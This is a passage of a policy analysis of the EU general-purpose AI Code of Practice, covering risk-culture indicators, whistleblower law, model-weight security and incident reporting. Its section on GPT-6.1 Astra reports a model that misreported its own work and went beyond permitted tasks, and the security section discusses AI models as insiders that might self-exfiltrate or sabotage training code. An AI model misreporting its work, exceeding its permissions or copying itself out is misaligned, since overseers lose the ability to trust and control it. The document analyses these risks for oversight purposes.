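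| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk | Minutes of release reviews, with objections and replies | Every meeting has an agenda item for objections, and nobody uses it | Earlier drafts and chat messages contain objections that the minutes omit |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | Bonus criteria, promotion files and reporting lines | The bonus plan has a safety criterion on which everyone gets full marks | Pay and promotions fall for teams that delayed a release |
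| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the Framework | The questionnaire, full results and response rates by department | The questions are vague, or go mainly to departments far from the risk | An outside body repeats the survey and gets different answers |
| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports appropriately | A case log with dates, outcomes and reasons | The company counts trivial complaints, or closes cases without acting | Auditors trace a sample of cases and ask the people who reported them |
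| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find | Dated notices and the policy itself | A link to the policy sits at the bottom of a long compliance email | Employment contracts or exit agreements contradict the policy |
| The company does not retaliate against people who publish concerns or take them to the authorities | Personnel files of people who spoke out | A written ban exists, but confidential settlements hide what happened | Known critics lose projects, get poor appraisals or leave |

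The annual notice is the easiest of these to verify but probably the least informative, since a company can send it on time every year without making staff feel safer. Non-retaliation is harder to verify but can reveal more. One proven case of punishing someone for speaking up would badly damage a company's claim to a healthy culture, but a clean record is weak evidence because staff may have been too afraid to speak.

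Incentives may be the most informative indicator, since they show what the company pays people to do. They are also hard to fix at an AI developer. Staff, including those who test models for danger, often hold much of their wealth in company shares, so a delayed release could cost the testers money however carefully the company designs its bonuses. The separation of roles in Measure 8.1 covers only the executive who monitors risk. This indicator extends independence to the employees who run the tests. The AI Office could ask who sets their pay and whether the head of a product can change a test after seeing the result.

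Records of employees challenging decisions can also mislead. Because the Commission and courts can demand internal documents, a cautious legal department may advise employees to raise doubts by telephone. The minutes might then record little of the debate, even at a company where people argue about risk vigorously. Another company could fill its minutes with minor objections to make its risk culture look healthy. It helps to ask whether an objection has ever changed a decision, and to speak to the person who made it.

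### A staff survey in numbers

Larkfield, the hypothetical company from the previous section, sends an anonymous survey to all 1,200 of its employees. It receives 300 replies, a response rate of 25%. Of the respondents, 276 agree that they would be comfortable raising a concern about systemic risk, so Larkfield reports a score of 92%.

The score covers only a quarter of the staff. From the survey alone, the true figure could be anywhere from 23%, if none of the 900 people who did not reply were comfortable, to 98%, if all of them were. Those 900 are unlikely to be a random sample of staff, because people who distrust management may also distrust its promise of anonymity.

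The score looks weaker when the results are split by department. The 400 employees in research are the most likely to see a dangerous capability first, but only 40 of them replied. The other 260 replies came from departments such as sales and finance. Larkfield therefore knows of only 36 people in research who are comfortable, even though 90% of that department's replies were positive.

The company's log of concerns shows that staff used the internal channel four times during the year. One report led to an extra test, and the safety team rejected another with written reasons. Larkfield closed the other two without recording a reason. The log does not support the 92% figure, but four reports do not prove that people were afraid either, because researchers may settle most problems with their managers.

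A year later, after managers have published their replies to earlier concerns, 840 people answer the survey and 655 say they are comfortable. The score has fallen from 92% to 78%. The log now contains 31 reports, of which 27 have a reasoned reply and nine led to a change. Even if everyone who didn't answer was uncomfortable, 55% of Larkfield's whole staff are now comfortable, compared with 23% the year before. The lower score is much better evidence of a healthy culture, but if the AI Office looked only at the headline figure, it would judge the earlier year to be the healthier one.

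### Whether outsiders can measure culture

Researchers in industries like construction, manufacturing and health care have long used questionnaires to measure "safety climate", meaning employees' shared view of how much priority their employer really gives safety. Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, find that workplaces with better scores tend to have fewer accidents. The correlations are usually between −0.1 and −0.4, depending on the study design and on whether researchers score individuals or whole groups. A correlation of −0.2 would account for about 4% of the variation in accidents, and one of −0.4 for about 16%.

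It is also unclear whether a better safety climate reduces accidents or accidents lower climate scores. Sharon Clarke's 2006 meta-analysis found only weak links between safety climate and accidents, and these held across settings only in studies that measured climate before counting accidents. In 2010, Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted an organisation's climate scores better than the scores predicted injuries. People who have seen a colleague hurt may rate their employer lower.

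This research supports using surveys as one source among several, but it transfers poorly to AI developers. Factories have enough minor injuries to test whether a questionnaire works. AI developers are so few, and disasters on the scale of systemic risk so rare, that nobody can check survey scores against such disasters. Questions about whether staff wear protective equipment also have no obvious equivalent for people who decide how hard to probe a model for hidden capabilities.

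Bank supervision is a closer comparison, because it also involves an authority examining the leadership of powerful companies. De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, began to supervise behaviour and culture at financial institutions after the 2007–2008 financial crisis, and hired organisational psychologists to work with its other supervisors. They read documents, survey and interview staff, and observe board meetings. They look for patterns that could lead to bad decisions, such as a dominant chief executive whom the other directors rarely contradict, and then discuss their findings with the board.

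The Dutch approach shows that a supervisor can examine culture in practice. Establishing whether it has made banks safer is harder, because nobody can observe the failures it may have prevented. The approach also depends on access to people. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* would have committed signatories to offering clarifications to the AI Office on request, including through interviews, but none of the ten Commitments in the final Code includes this.

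Sceptics object that people start to fake a healthy risk culture once it is assessed. Managers learn which words the assessor likes, remind staff before a survey that good scores matter, and behave well while observed. The more weight the AI Office gives an indicator, the more reason a company has to manipulate it. Larkfield could have raised its response rate by making managers stand over their teams while they filled in the survey, but the answers would have been worthless.

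The objection is strong against announced surveys and prepared presentations, but weaker against records that people made for other purposes, such as old chat messages, promotion decisions and test logs, because staging those would require many people to keep up a consistent pretence for years. Some performances may also do good, since a manager who answers every concern in writing only to impress the regulator still has to think of an answer. On balance, outside assessment seems better at finding an unhealthy culture than at certifying a healthy one. Punished critics and ignored reports are fairly clear warnings, but their absence could mean either that the culture is healthy or that the company hides its problems.

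### Whistleblower law and the non-retaliation indicator

Directive (EU) 2019/1937 protects employees who report wrongdoing in the EU, and each member state implements it through its own legislation. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act.

The Directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, trainees, job applicants and former employees. They must have had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true when they reported it. They may report inside the company or go straight to a competent authority. Protection for going public is narrower. It generally applies only if the person first reported to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time, although a person may go public at once if, for example, the public is in imminent danger.

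Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. If a whistleblower suffers harm at work and takes the employer to court, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves that it had other grounds.

Under recital (d), Measure 8.3 applies without prejudice to the Directive, so a company cannot defend a dismissal by arguing that the indicators are optional.

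The non-retaliation indicator covers a wider range of information than the Directive. The Directive protects reports about breaches of law, whereas the indicator concerns information about systemic risks, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. Suppose a researcher believes her company's tests systematically miss a biological capability, but cannot tell whether the tests were unlawful. The indicator covers her if she takes the information to the authorities. To rely on the Directive, she would have to connect her concern to a breach, for instance of the duty in Article 55(1)(b) to assess systemic risk. A person could probably make that argument about many serious safety concerns, but she would have to make it before knowing whether a court would agree.

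The indicator also mentions people who publish information, without the Directive's conditions on going public. It has no territorial limit, which could matter because several of the largest signatories do most of their research in the United States or the United Kingdom, where the Directive's protection is doubtful. The indicator is narrower than the Directive in that it refers only to publishing and informing authorities, so a researcher who complains only to her manager depends on the Directive or on the separate indicator for internal channels.

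The main difference is that the Directive gives a worker rights she can enforce in court, whereas the indicator gives her none directly. A signatory that punished her would weaken its claim to a healthy risk culture, and the AI Office could draw conclusions from that, but she could not use Measure 8.3 to get her job back.

### How the wording changed

Non-retaliation had a much stronger position in the Code's third draft, published four months before the final version. It was its own Commitment (II.13), separate from the one on risk culture. Signatories would have promised not to retaliate against "any worker" who gave the AI Office or a national authority information about systemic risks from the Signatories' models. They would also have had to tell workers at least once a year about an AI Office mailbox for such information, if one existed.

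The final text protects any person instead of only workers, extends to publishing information, and lists forms of retaliation such as demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and a hostile work environment. But it weakened the obligation by turning the promise not to retaliate into one example in a list, and by requiring that the person have reasonable grounds to believe the information. The annual notice now concerns the company's own whistleblower policy instead of a direct channel to the regulator. Companies might prefer this, since their own policies will usually direct people to internal channels first.

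The drafters may have thought a separate Commitment unnecessary because the Directive would soon apply to the Act. Civil-society groups criticised the last phase of drafting in general. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice*, a review by a Dutch organisation that took part in the process, welcomed the requirement to foster a strong risk culture but complained that several closed-door workshops with providers followed the open rounds of comment and that the result relied heavily on existing industry practice. ALLAI did not connect the workshops to the change on retaliation, so they are only one possible explanation for it.

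### What companies have published about whistleblowing

A company's exit agreements are a better test of whether it meets the whistleblower indicators than its policy document, because the contracts can differ from the policy. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. A regulator who had read only the company's public statements on safety would have missed these clauses. After the reports, OpenAI said that it would not enforce them.

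OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns later in 2024. When the Future of Life Institute graded seven developers in its summer 2025 AI Safety Index, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Other signatories may have published theirs since. Under the Code, publication is one way to make a policy readily available to workers, but it is not required. Posting the policy on an internal website would also be enough, although outsiders could not then compare it with the law.

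In the October 2024 version of its scaling policy, Anthropic promised that staff could anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer of possible breaches of the policy, and that it would not use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. These promises match the Code's indicators fairly well, but one holder of that office, Kaplan, was also the chief science officer. An employee with doubts about a research decision might have preferred to report to someone less involved in research.

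In September 2025, California adopted SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that requires some of the same things. It protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they disclose certain catastrophic dangers. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel for these employees and to keep the person who made a report informed of progress. A signatory with its research staff in California could use records from that channel to support two of the indicators in Measure 8.3.

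### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A company can run surveys and write policies with little sacrifice, so a decision that requires a sacrifice may be better evidence of its priorities. As Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its flagship model GPT-6 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product.

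Internal tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra found that the model did not always tell users accurately what it had done and that it went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that anything concerning safety involves "a trade-off". According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had become less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

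OpenAI appears to have given something up by cancelling the release. reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which relays a Wall Street Journal story, describes the model as better than its predecessors at writing and at completing demanding tasks without human help. The announcement came one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company has often presented new models. On the most favourable reading, the safety team found a problem and the company listened to the team despite the inconvenient timing, which is roughly the behaviour Measure 8.3 calls for.

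Commercial caution could explain OpenAI's decision to scrap the launch equally well. An assistant that misreports its own work and exceeds its permissions is a poor product, and business customers might have rejected it. The company was also under unusual pressure. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that in the preceding months OpenAI models had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face and accessed an Australian health database. Another public failure would have been expensive. A company with a weak risk culture might therefore have made the same choice.

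The size of the sacrifice is uncertain too. GPT-6 Astra remained available, and OpenAI has not published an estimate of lost revenue. Press accounts also differ on how final the decision was, which matters because a delay would be a much less costly signal than a cancellation. According to reporter.gr, OpenAI abandoned the release and moved the effort to the safety of future models, whereas Mint wrote of a pause and of work on safety "before releasing Astra or future models".

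Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, thinks the decision suggests that OpenAI takes its duty to limit harm seriously, and gives the company "a fair bit of credit". He still finds the episode worrying, because he thinks a private company should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. A new chief executive or a shortage of money could change even a healthy culture, and the public would have little say.

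Public accounts omit details that would help an outsider choose between these readings. Free Press Journal notes that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations that the Wall Street Journal's report did not name. OpenAI has not published the model's scores or the threshold for releasing it. If the company set that threshold before testing, the decision would be good evidence that its process works. If executives chose it afterwards, the decision would depend more on their judgement and the mood that week.

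It would also help to know who first raised the concern, whether anyone argued for release, and how OpenAI had treated similar results when no outsiders were watching. A company chooses which cancelled launches to announce, and rarely announces launches it approved over an objection. The decision is better evidence of what OpenAI's leaders would give up in September 2026 than a survey would be, but a good survey would reveal much more about whether a junior researcher feels able to object.

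A signatory must submit a Model Report by the time it places a model on the market, so a model shelved before release may never have one. The AI Office may then have to ask for the relevant records. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of key decisions in their assessment and mitigation of systemic risk and to show them to the AI Office on request. If the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was part of that assessment, OpenAI should be able to produce the test results, the criterion it applied and an account of how it decided.

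## Securing models against theft and misuse from inside

A model that a company decides not to release, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, still exists on the company's servers as files containing its parameters, or weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who copied these files could run the model without the company's consent. Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect their models against outsiders who might try this, and against people and software that already have access.

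A stolen copy of a model can be more dangerous than the service a company sells. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that many safeguards are part of the weights, so a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version. The thief also avoids the cost of training, which makes up most of the expense. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words.

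### What the Commitment protects and for how long

Commitment 6 covers the systemic risks that could arise from unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and theft. The Code does not define these terms. In ordinary usage, an unauthorised release makes the parameters public without the provider's approval, as happened in 2023 when a language model from Meta leaked online. Unauthorised access includes reading, using or altering a model without permission, even if no copy leaves the company, while theft involves taking a copy out of the company.

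Signatories must provide "adequate" cybersecurity so that the remaining risk is acceptable under the criteria they set for Commitment 4. They therefore need some idea of how likely a theft is and how much harm it would cause, but they do not have to make theft impossible.

The duty lasts for a model's whole life, including its training, until the provider securely deletes the parameters or they become available for public download. It does not apply if anyone can already download a more capable model. Withdrawing a model from the market or shelving it before release does not end the duty. A model that customers use over the internet also remains covered, because they receive its answers but not its parameters. The Code calls such parameters "unreleased", even if many people use the model.

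### The Security Goal

Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to define a Security Goal that specifies which attackers its security measures should withstand. The Goal must cover non-state external threats, insider threats and "other expected threat actors", and take into account at least the current and expected capabilities of the signatory's models.

In the glossary, Samwald and colleagues define the non-state attacker as a group roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on a single operation. The group already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company it targets. A signatory with 40 employees must prepare for the same kind of attacker as Google, because the definition applies to every signatory and Commitment 6 has no simpler version for SMEs.

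Insider threats have no such limits on skill or money. They include disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have taken jobs at the company, senior managers and AI models with access to sensitive resources. Accidental leaks also count, so a Goal that covered only malicious staff would be incomplete.

Larkfield, the hypothetical company from the previous sections, might first write that it will "protect its models against hackers". This would fail the Measure because it doesn't say how capable the hackers are and leaves out insiders. A better version would cover the non-state attackers described in the Code and name employees, contractors, executives and the models that Larkfield's own engineers use as possible insider threats. It would also say whether Larkfield expects any other attackers. If its next model will be much better at finding software flaws, Larkfield has to consider who might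 want that model before it finishes training.

The choice of Goal affects everything else in the Commitment because the appropriate security measures depend on it, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes. The signatory's Model Report must describe the Goal and how the signatory meets it. In its revised sample framework, METR (2025) also reads Measure 1.1 as requiring the company-wide Framework to cover compliance with Commitment 6.

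### RAND's security levels and the third draft

RAND's report has the best-known scale for comparing such goals. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists, and defined five security levels by the attackers a system can "likely thwart". The last column below compares each level with the Code.

| RAND level | Attackers | Relation to the minimum Security Goal |
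|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attempts | Below the minimum |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort | Below the minimum |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Closest match |
| 4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | Covered only if the signatory expects such attackers |
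| 5 | The most capable institutions in their top-priority operations | Covered only if the signatory expects such attackers |

RAND's Level 3 matches the Code well because both cover insiders as well as organised outsiders. RAND grouped these threats because robust defence against either requires a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* would have required signatories to meet at least RAND's level 3 "or equivalent" and work towards higher goals, such as levels 4 and 5. The final Code describes an attacker instead of setting a level, and mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance with which signatories can compare their measures. METR's sample framework kept level 3 as its minimum, with higher requirements for riskier models.

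Dropping the RAND security level did not much change the minimum attacker that signatories must protect against, but it removed the link to RAND's detailed list of protections. For level 3, that list includes two independent layers of security and protection of the whole supply chain, from software to air conditioning. The Code's own list of controls, in Appendix 4, mentions neither. The drafters had a reason not to import RAND's lists, because RAND did not intend them as a compliance standard. However, Measure 6.2 requires signatories to meet their Security Goal, and the controls in Appendix 4 are only the minimum. A signatory that implements all of them but buys servers from unchecked suppliers could still fall short of its Goal.

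The third draft also protected training data, training code and algorithmic insights, the techniques that make a model better or cheaper to train. Commitment 6 no longer names them, although it cites recital 115 of the Act, which mentions securing algorithms and data sets as well as weights. The omission could matter a great deal, because a competitor who learned a company's methods could save years of research without copying the model's weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

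Such knowledge is also much harder to protect. Parameters can stay on a few guarded servers, whereas insights are in documents, chat messages and people's heads. Strict protection would interfere with how researchers talk to colleagues, travel and publish. That may be why the drafters narrowed the Commitment. However, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think protection equivalent to level 3 is feasible within a recognisable corporate structure.

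### If the Goal stops below state attackers

A Security Goal that covers only the two named groups leaves out foreign intelligence agencies, the groups they sponsor, and any non-state group with substantially more money or people than the Code's definition allows. These attackers have some of the strongest reasons to want an advanced model, because stealing one could erase a rival country's technological lead.

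Whether a signatory may leave states out depends on whether they count as "other expected threat actors". The company decides which actors it expects, but a developer of one of the world's most capable models would struggle to argue that no state is interested. The fact that it has noticed no attempts would be weak evidence, because national security experts told RAND that the public never learns of most attacks by the best-resourced states, and such intruders often remain undetected for years. RAND also warns that weights are much harder to secure if the company is located in a country whose intelligence services use state powers against domestic targets.

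A rule requiring every signatory to withstand attacks by any state might be impossible to follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years, and that developers lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments have. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that companies may need government help to protect their insights at the two highest security levels. Level 5 has a dedicated standard, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first revision assumes attackers with expertise years ahead of public knowledge.

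The Code allows a signatory that cannot stop a state from stealing its model to say so and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, for instance because the state could already do whatever the model would help it do. This argument is plausible for a model that gives modest help with cyberattacks, but much weaker for one that could automate AI research. It also assumes that the state would keep the model to itself.

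### The five groups of controls

Appendix 4 sorts security measures into five groups and lists for each one an objective and a control that serves it. The table gives some of the measures.

| Group | Purpose | Examples of listed controls |
|---|---|---|
| General security | Keep intruders off the network and prevent malicious code from running | Multi-factor authentication; regular software updates |
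| Stored parameters | Account for every copy and prevent unauthorised copying or reading | A secure register of all devices and places that hold parameters; encryption |
| Interfaces | Restrict what people and programs can do with parameters in use | Access only for those who need it, checked at least every six months; limits on output rate |
| Insider threats | Stop staff, contractors or models from taking or sabotaging a model | Background checks; isolated environments for running models |
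| Assurance | Test the other controls, and detect and respond to attacks | Frequent simulated attacks; a security team that monitors alerts |

The general measures are standard practice at well-run companies in any industry. They include "zero trust" architecture, in which the network checks every access request, even from inside the company.

The measures for stored parameters are more specific to AI. The first is a register of where copies are kept, because a company cannot guard a copy it has forgotten, such as one left on a research server after an experiment. Signatories must also encrypt the parameters in transit and, as appropriate, in storage, with at least 256-bit security. The parameters are most exposed when the model runs, because the computer then has to decrypt them. The appendix therefore lists confidential computing, in which special hardware shields data even from the machine's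 administrators. RAND lists this technique only at level 4, so the Code goes beyond the level 3 list here, although it requires the technique only "as appropriate".

Controls on interfaces can slow theft because advanced models are large and can fill several terabytes. Copying a two-terabyte model out over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours. If the company limited outgoing data to ten megabits per second, it would take more than 18 days, which gives the security team far more time to notice. Such limits should not disrupt much ordinary work, because most employees who work with a model never need to read its parameters directly.

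Signatories carry out background checks on employees and contractors before letting them read or alter unreleased parameters, or the systems that control access to them. They also train staff to recognise and report insider threats. RAND's experts disagreed about how feasible many kinds of attack were, but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

The Code allows signatories to phase in the required measures as a model's capabilities increase, so a small early version may need less protection than the finished model. This makes sense during training, but because a secure data centre can take longer to build than a model takes to improve, signatories must plan ahead to have the later measures ready when the model needs them.

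### Replacing a listed control

If a control listed in Appendix 4 does not suit a signatory's organisation or computer systems, Measure 6.2 lets the signatory use another that achieves the objective the appendix sets for it. The signatory then has to explain in its Model Report how the alternative does so.

Larkfield, for example, rents computing power from a cloud company and cannot decide who enters the data centre. It could meet the objective of preventing unauthorised physical access with a contract that limits entry to named staff, along with the cloud company's entry logs and inspection reports. This differs from the listed control, but Larkfield can show that it serves the same purpose.

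Replacing background checks with confidentiality agreements would be harder to defend. The objective is to protect parameters from people who seek a job to gain access to them, and a confidentiality agreement would not screen those people out. Where national employment law restricts background checks, Larkfield could instead deny new employees access to parameters for their first year and require two people to approve every sensitive operation. It is debatable whether these measures would achieve the objective, but Larkfield's explanation would at least address it.

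This flexibility is useful because good security practice changes quickly. But it also makes compliance harder to compare, since two signatories with equally good security might use very different controls.

### AI models as insiders

The Code counts AI models among the insiders, so it treats a model as a possible attacker as well as something worth stealing. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, describes self-exfiltration as a model copying itself, or enabling its own continued operation, outside the provider's controlled environment. The Code's definition is broader in one respect, because it may cover a model that only gains unauthorised access to its parameters in secure storage.

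Developers increasingly let models write code and operate computers inside the company, where a model can have much the same access as a junior engineer. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were being tested at the time. A model can also cause harm without hostile intentions. For example, it might copy files to an unsafe place because that helped it finish a task.

Some controls for human insiders, such as background checks and training on industrial espionage, do not apply to models. Others work for both, such as limiting access to what a task requires and raising an alert when a person or model copies parameters to an unmanaged device. Specifically for models, Appendix 4 lists sandboxes, which are isolated environments where a model can run code without reaching other systems.

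The appendix gives less detail on sabotage. Its objective covers sabotage of both the training and the use of models, but it lists only one control, checking training data for signs of tampering. If a signatory's models write the software that trains their successors, checking the data will not reveal a change in that software. The signatory would need further measures, such as human review of sensitive code, to meet the objective.

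### The exemption for models weaker than an open one

Commitment 6 does not apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download, regardless of who published that model or whether they signed the Code. A signatory's security duties for a model can therefore end when a competitor releases a more capable one for download.

The exemption may apply soon after a model is released. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated in 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If a leading company released a major model every 110 days, the interval mentioned earlier, open models would catch up with each release after about 120 days, roughly ten days after its successor appeared. The company would usually have only one released model under Commitment 6, plus any more capable models it was still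 developing. A company whose best model was six months behind the leaders might have no models under the commitment.

However, the four-month gap is an average, and a model can be behind in most subjects but ahead in a dangerous one. The Code does not specify whether an open model must be better at everything or only overall. The rule of interpretation in recital (i) favours a strict reading. On that reading, a signatory's model would remain covered if it was better than every open model at designing pathogens, for example, even if it was worse at other tasks. A model exactly as capable as the best open one would also remain covered, because it is not inferior.

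The comparison applies to each version of a model separately. If a company's public version is weaker than an open model but an internal version, fine-tuned for cybersecurity research, is stronger, only the public version would be exempt. A signatory also cannot combine the strengths of several open models, because a single open model must be superior by itself.

There is a good case for the exemption. Nobody gains much by stealing a model when a better one is free, and RAND itself sees no value in securing individual copies of a model that is already public. Security staff are scarce, and guarding an outdated model could take them away from guarding one that attackers want. The exemption also spares smaller companies from having to defend a model against ten professional hackers who would gain little from stealing it.

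The case for the exemption is weaker for harms other than copying. An intruder might alter a model that a hospital or bank relies on, and the existence of a better open model would not help the altered model's users. Yet the exemption removes the whole Commitment, including the measures against sabotage. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the techniques a company used to build them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, and those techniques may be newer than anything in the open model. A company also cannot build strong security in a few weeks, so one that relies on the exemption for its current model could be unprepared when its next model overtakes the open ones.

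The exemption seems useful for setting priorities, but treating it as a reason to do nothing seems risky. The Act also has no equivalent exemption. Article 55(1)(d) requires adequate cybersecurity for every model with systemic risk, so a signatory whose model is exempt from Commitment 6 still has that legal duty. The signatory could argue that little protection is adequate for a model that offers a thief nothing new, but it would have to make that argument under the Act, without a Measure to support it.

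### Outside security reviews

Appendix 4.5 lists regular independent security reviews, but its objective is external validation "if internal expertise is inadequate". A signatory with a large, experienced security team could conclude that it needs no external review. If it does commission one, the reviewer must be free from its control and must not depend on it financially or operationally.

The Code is stricter about outside tests of a model's capabilities than about outside security reviews. Signatories must normally use independent evaluators for capability tests, and must justify in the Model Report any decision not to. For security, they must provide any available reports from outside reviewers, subject to confidentiality, but the Code does not require them to explain specifically why there was no review. RAND is also more demanding on security, recommending mandatory external reviews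 from level 2 and, at level 3, an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code.

A carefully chosen outside team can review security confidentially, which is how banks and defence companies test their systems. This is possible even though a reviewer who learns where the weaknesses are becomes a security risk, and a published report could help an attacker. Internal experts can be excellent and still overlook flaws in something they designed, so the condition about inadequate expertise seems to address the wrong problem.

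Experience in other industries suggests that requirements alone are not enough. A separate RAND report examined how regulators get companies in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care to follow security standards. It identified four foundations: leadership and institutional capacity, clear requirements, verification of compliance, and enforcement. Commitment 6 sets requirements, but much of the verification depends on what signatories choose to test and report.

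### What developers claim and what assessors find

Companies' public security claims usually describe the attackers they have in mind, and these can differ considerably between signatories of the Code. When Anthropic, one of the signatories, released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a security standard called ASL-3, aimed at non-state attackers such as criminal groups and corporate spies. The standard excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Excluding sophisticated insiders would be difficult to reconcile with Measure 6.1, because the Code's definition of insider threats does not exempt them.

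Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework recommended a level on RAND's scale for each dangerous capability, from level 2 for significant help with cyberattacks to level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Level 2 is meant to stop weaker attackers than the final Code's minimum, so Google would need a higher Goal for any model that Commitment 6 covers. Both statements predate the final Code, and the companies may have strengthened their security since.

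The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that security varies across the industry and may not be sufficient against sophisticated attackers. Some developers had committed to protecting their model weights from cybercrime syndicates and insiders, roughly RAND's security level 3, while others had made no public commitment. A commitment does not show that a developer has reached that level, so even the developers that made one may be less secure than their statements suggest.

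Vague security commitments are harder to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers partly on whether they paired each threshold for dangerous capabilities with a measurable level of security. One developer promised to make theft "extremely difficult", first for non-state attackers and eventually for states, using measures based on RAND's report, but only once its models proved proficient at certain threats. It scored 0% on this criterion because none of its security thresholds was quantitative. A signatory that adopts the Code's definition of a non-state attacker, which states a team size, duration and budget, gives reviewers a much more specific standard to test against.

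*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares passages from companies' public documents with each safety and security measure in the third draft of the Code. This can show which practices a company has announced, but not how good its security is, because the amount a company publishes may not reflect the quality of its security.

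The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model by 2024, but a leak by someone with permission to use a model is not necessarily a theft. The lack of known thefts is mildly reassuring about ordinary criminals, who would probably try to sell or publish what they stole, but much less so about intelligence agencies, which would have strong reasons to keep a theft secret.

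## Reporting serious incidents

Commitment 9 requires signatories to track serious incidents throughout a model's life, document them, and report them with possible corrective measures. Signatories must also give this work resources that match the severity of the incident and the degree of the model's involvement. Under the same commitment, a signatory that discovers the theft of its model's parameters may have to tell the AI Office within five days.

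### The definition in Article 3(49)

The Code has no definition of "serious incident" of its own, so the one in Article 3(49) of the Act applies. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, reproduces it almost in full. It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of how critical infrastructure is managed or operated;
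- an infringement of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition of a serious incident sets no minimum scale. If a chatbot encouraged one user to take a fatal overdose, that death could be a serious incident. The definition does require actual harm, so it would exclude a case where a model came within minutes of shutting down a national power grid before an engineer stopped it.

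Article 3(49) refers to AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, whereas Article 55 applies to the providers of the models inside them. Recital 115 connects the two by referring to serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model". The test under Commitment 9 is similarly whether the involvement of a signatory's model led to the harm. A model can be involved without malfunctioning, for instance if it gives a criminal the help he asked for. The recital's mention of development suggests that an incident can happen before release, although it is less clear how far the duties apply to models still in testing.

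### Whether a stolen model is a serious incident

Only one entry in the Code's reporting timetable, a "serious cybersecurity breach", has no counterpart in Article 3(49). It includes cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights, whether by an intruder or the model itself.

Suppose an intruder copies the parameters of a model belonging to Larkfield, the hypothetical company from earlier sections, but has not yet used them. Nobody has died and no infrastructure has failed. It is doubtful whether the theft counts as serious harm to property under Article 3(49), because Larkfield still has its model. Larkfield could argue that it does, since EU law protects intellectual property and the loss of secrecy is permanent. A breach that exposes customers' conversations fits the definition of a serious incident more easily, because it may involve an infringement of data protection law.

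On a narrow reading, the five-day deadline applies only to breaches that also cause one of the harms in the Act, such as an attack that wipes a company's servers. The glossary supports this reading because it gives the Act's definition of a term priority over any competing interpretation. On a broad reading, signatories have promised to report every serious breach on the list. Recital (i) supports this reading because it focuses on systemic risk, and a stolen model in unknown hands is an obvious source of that risk.

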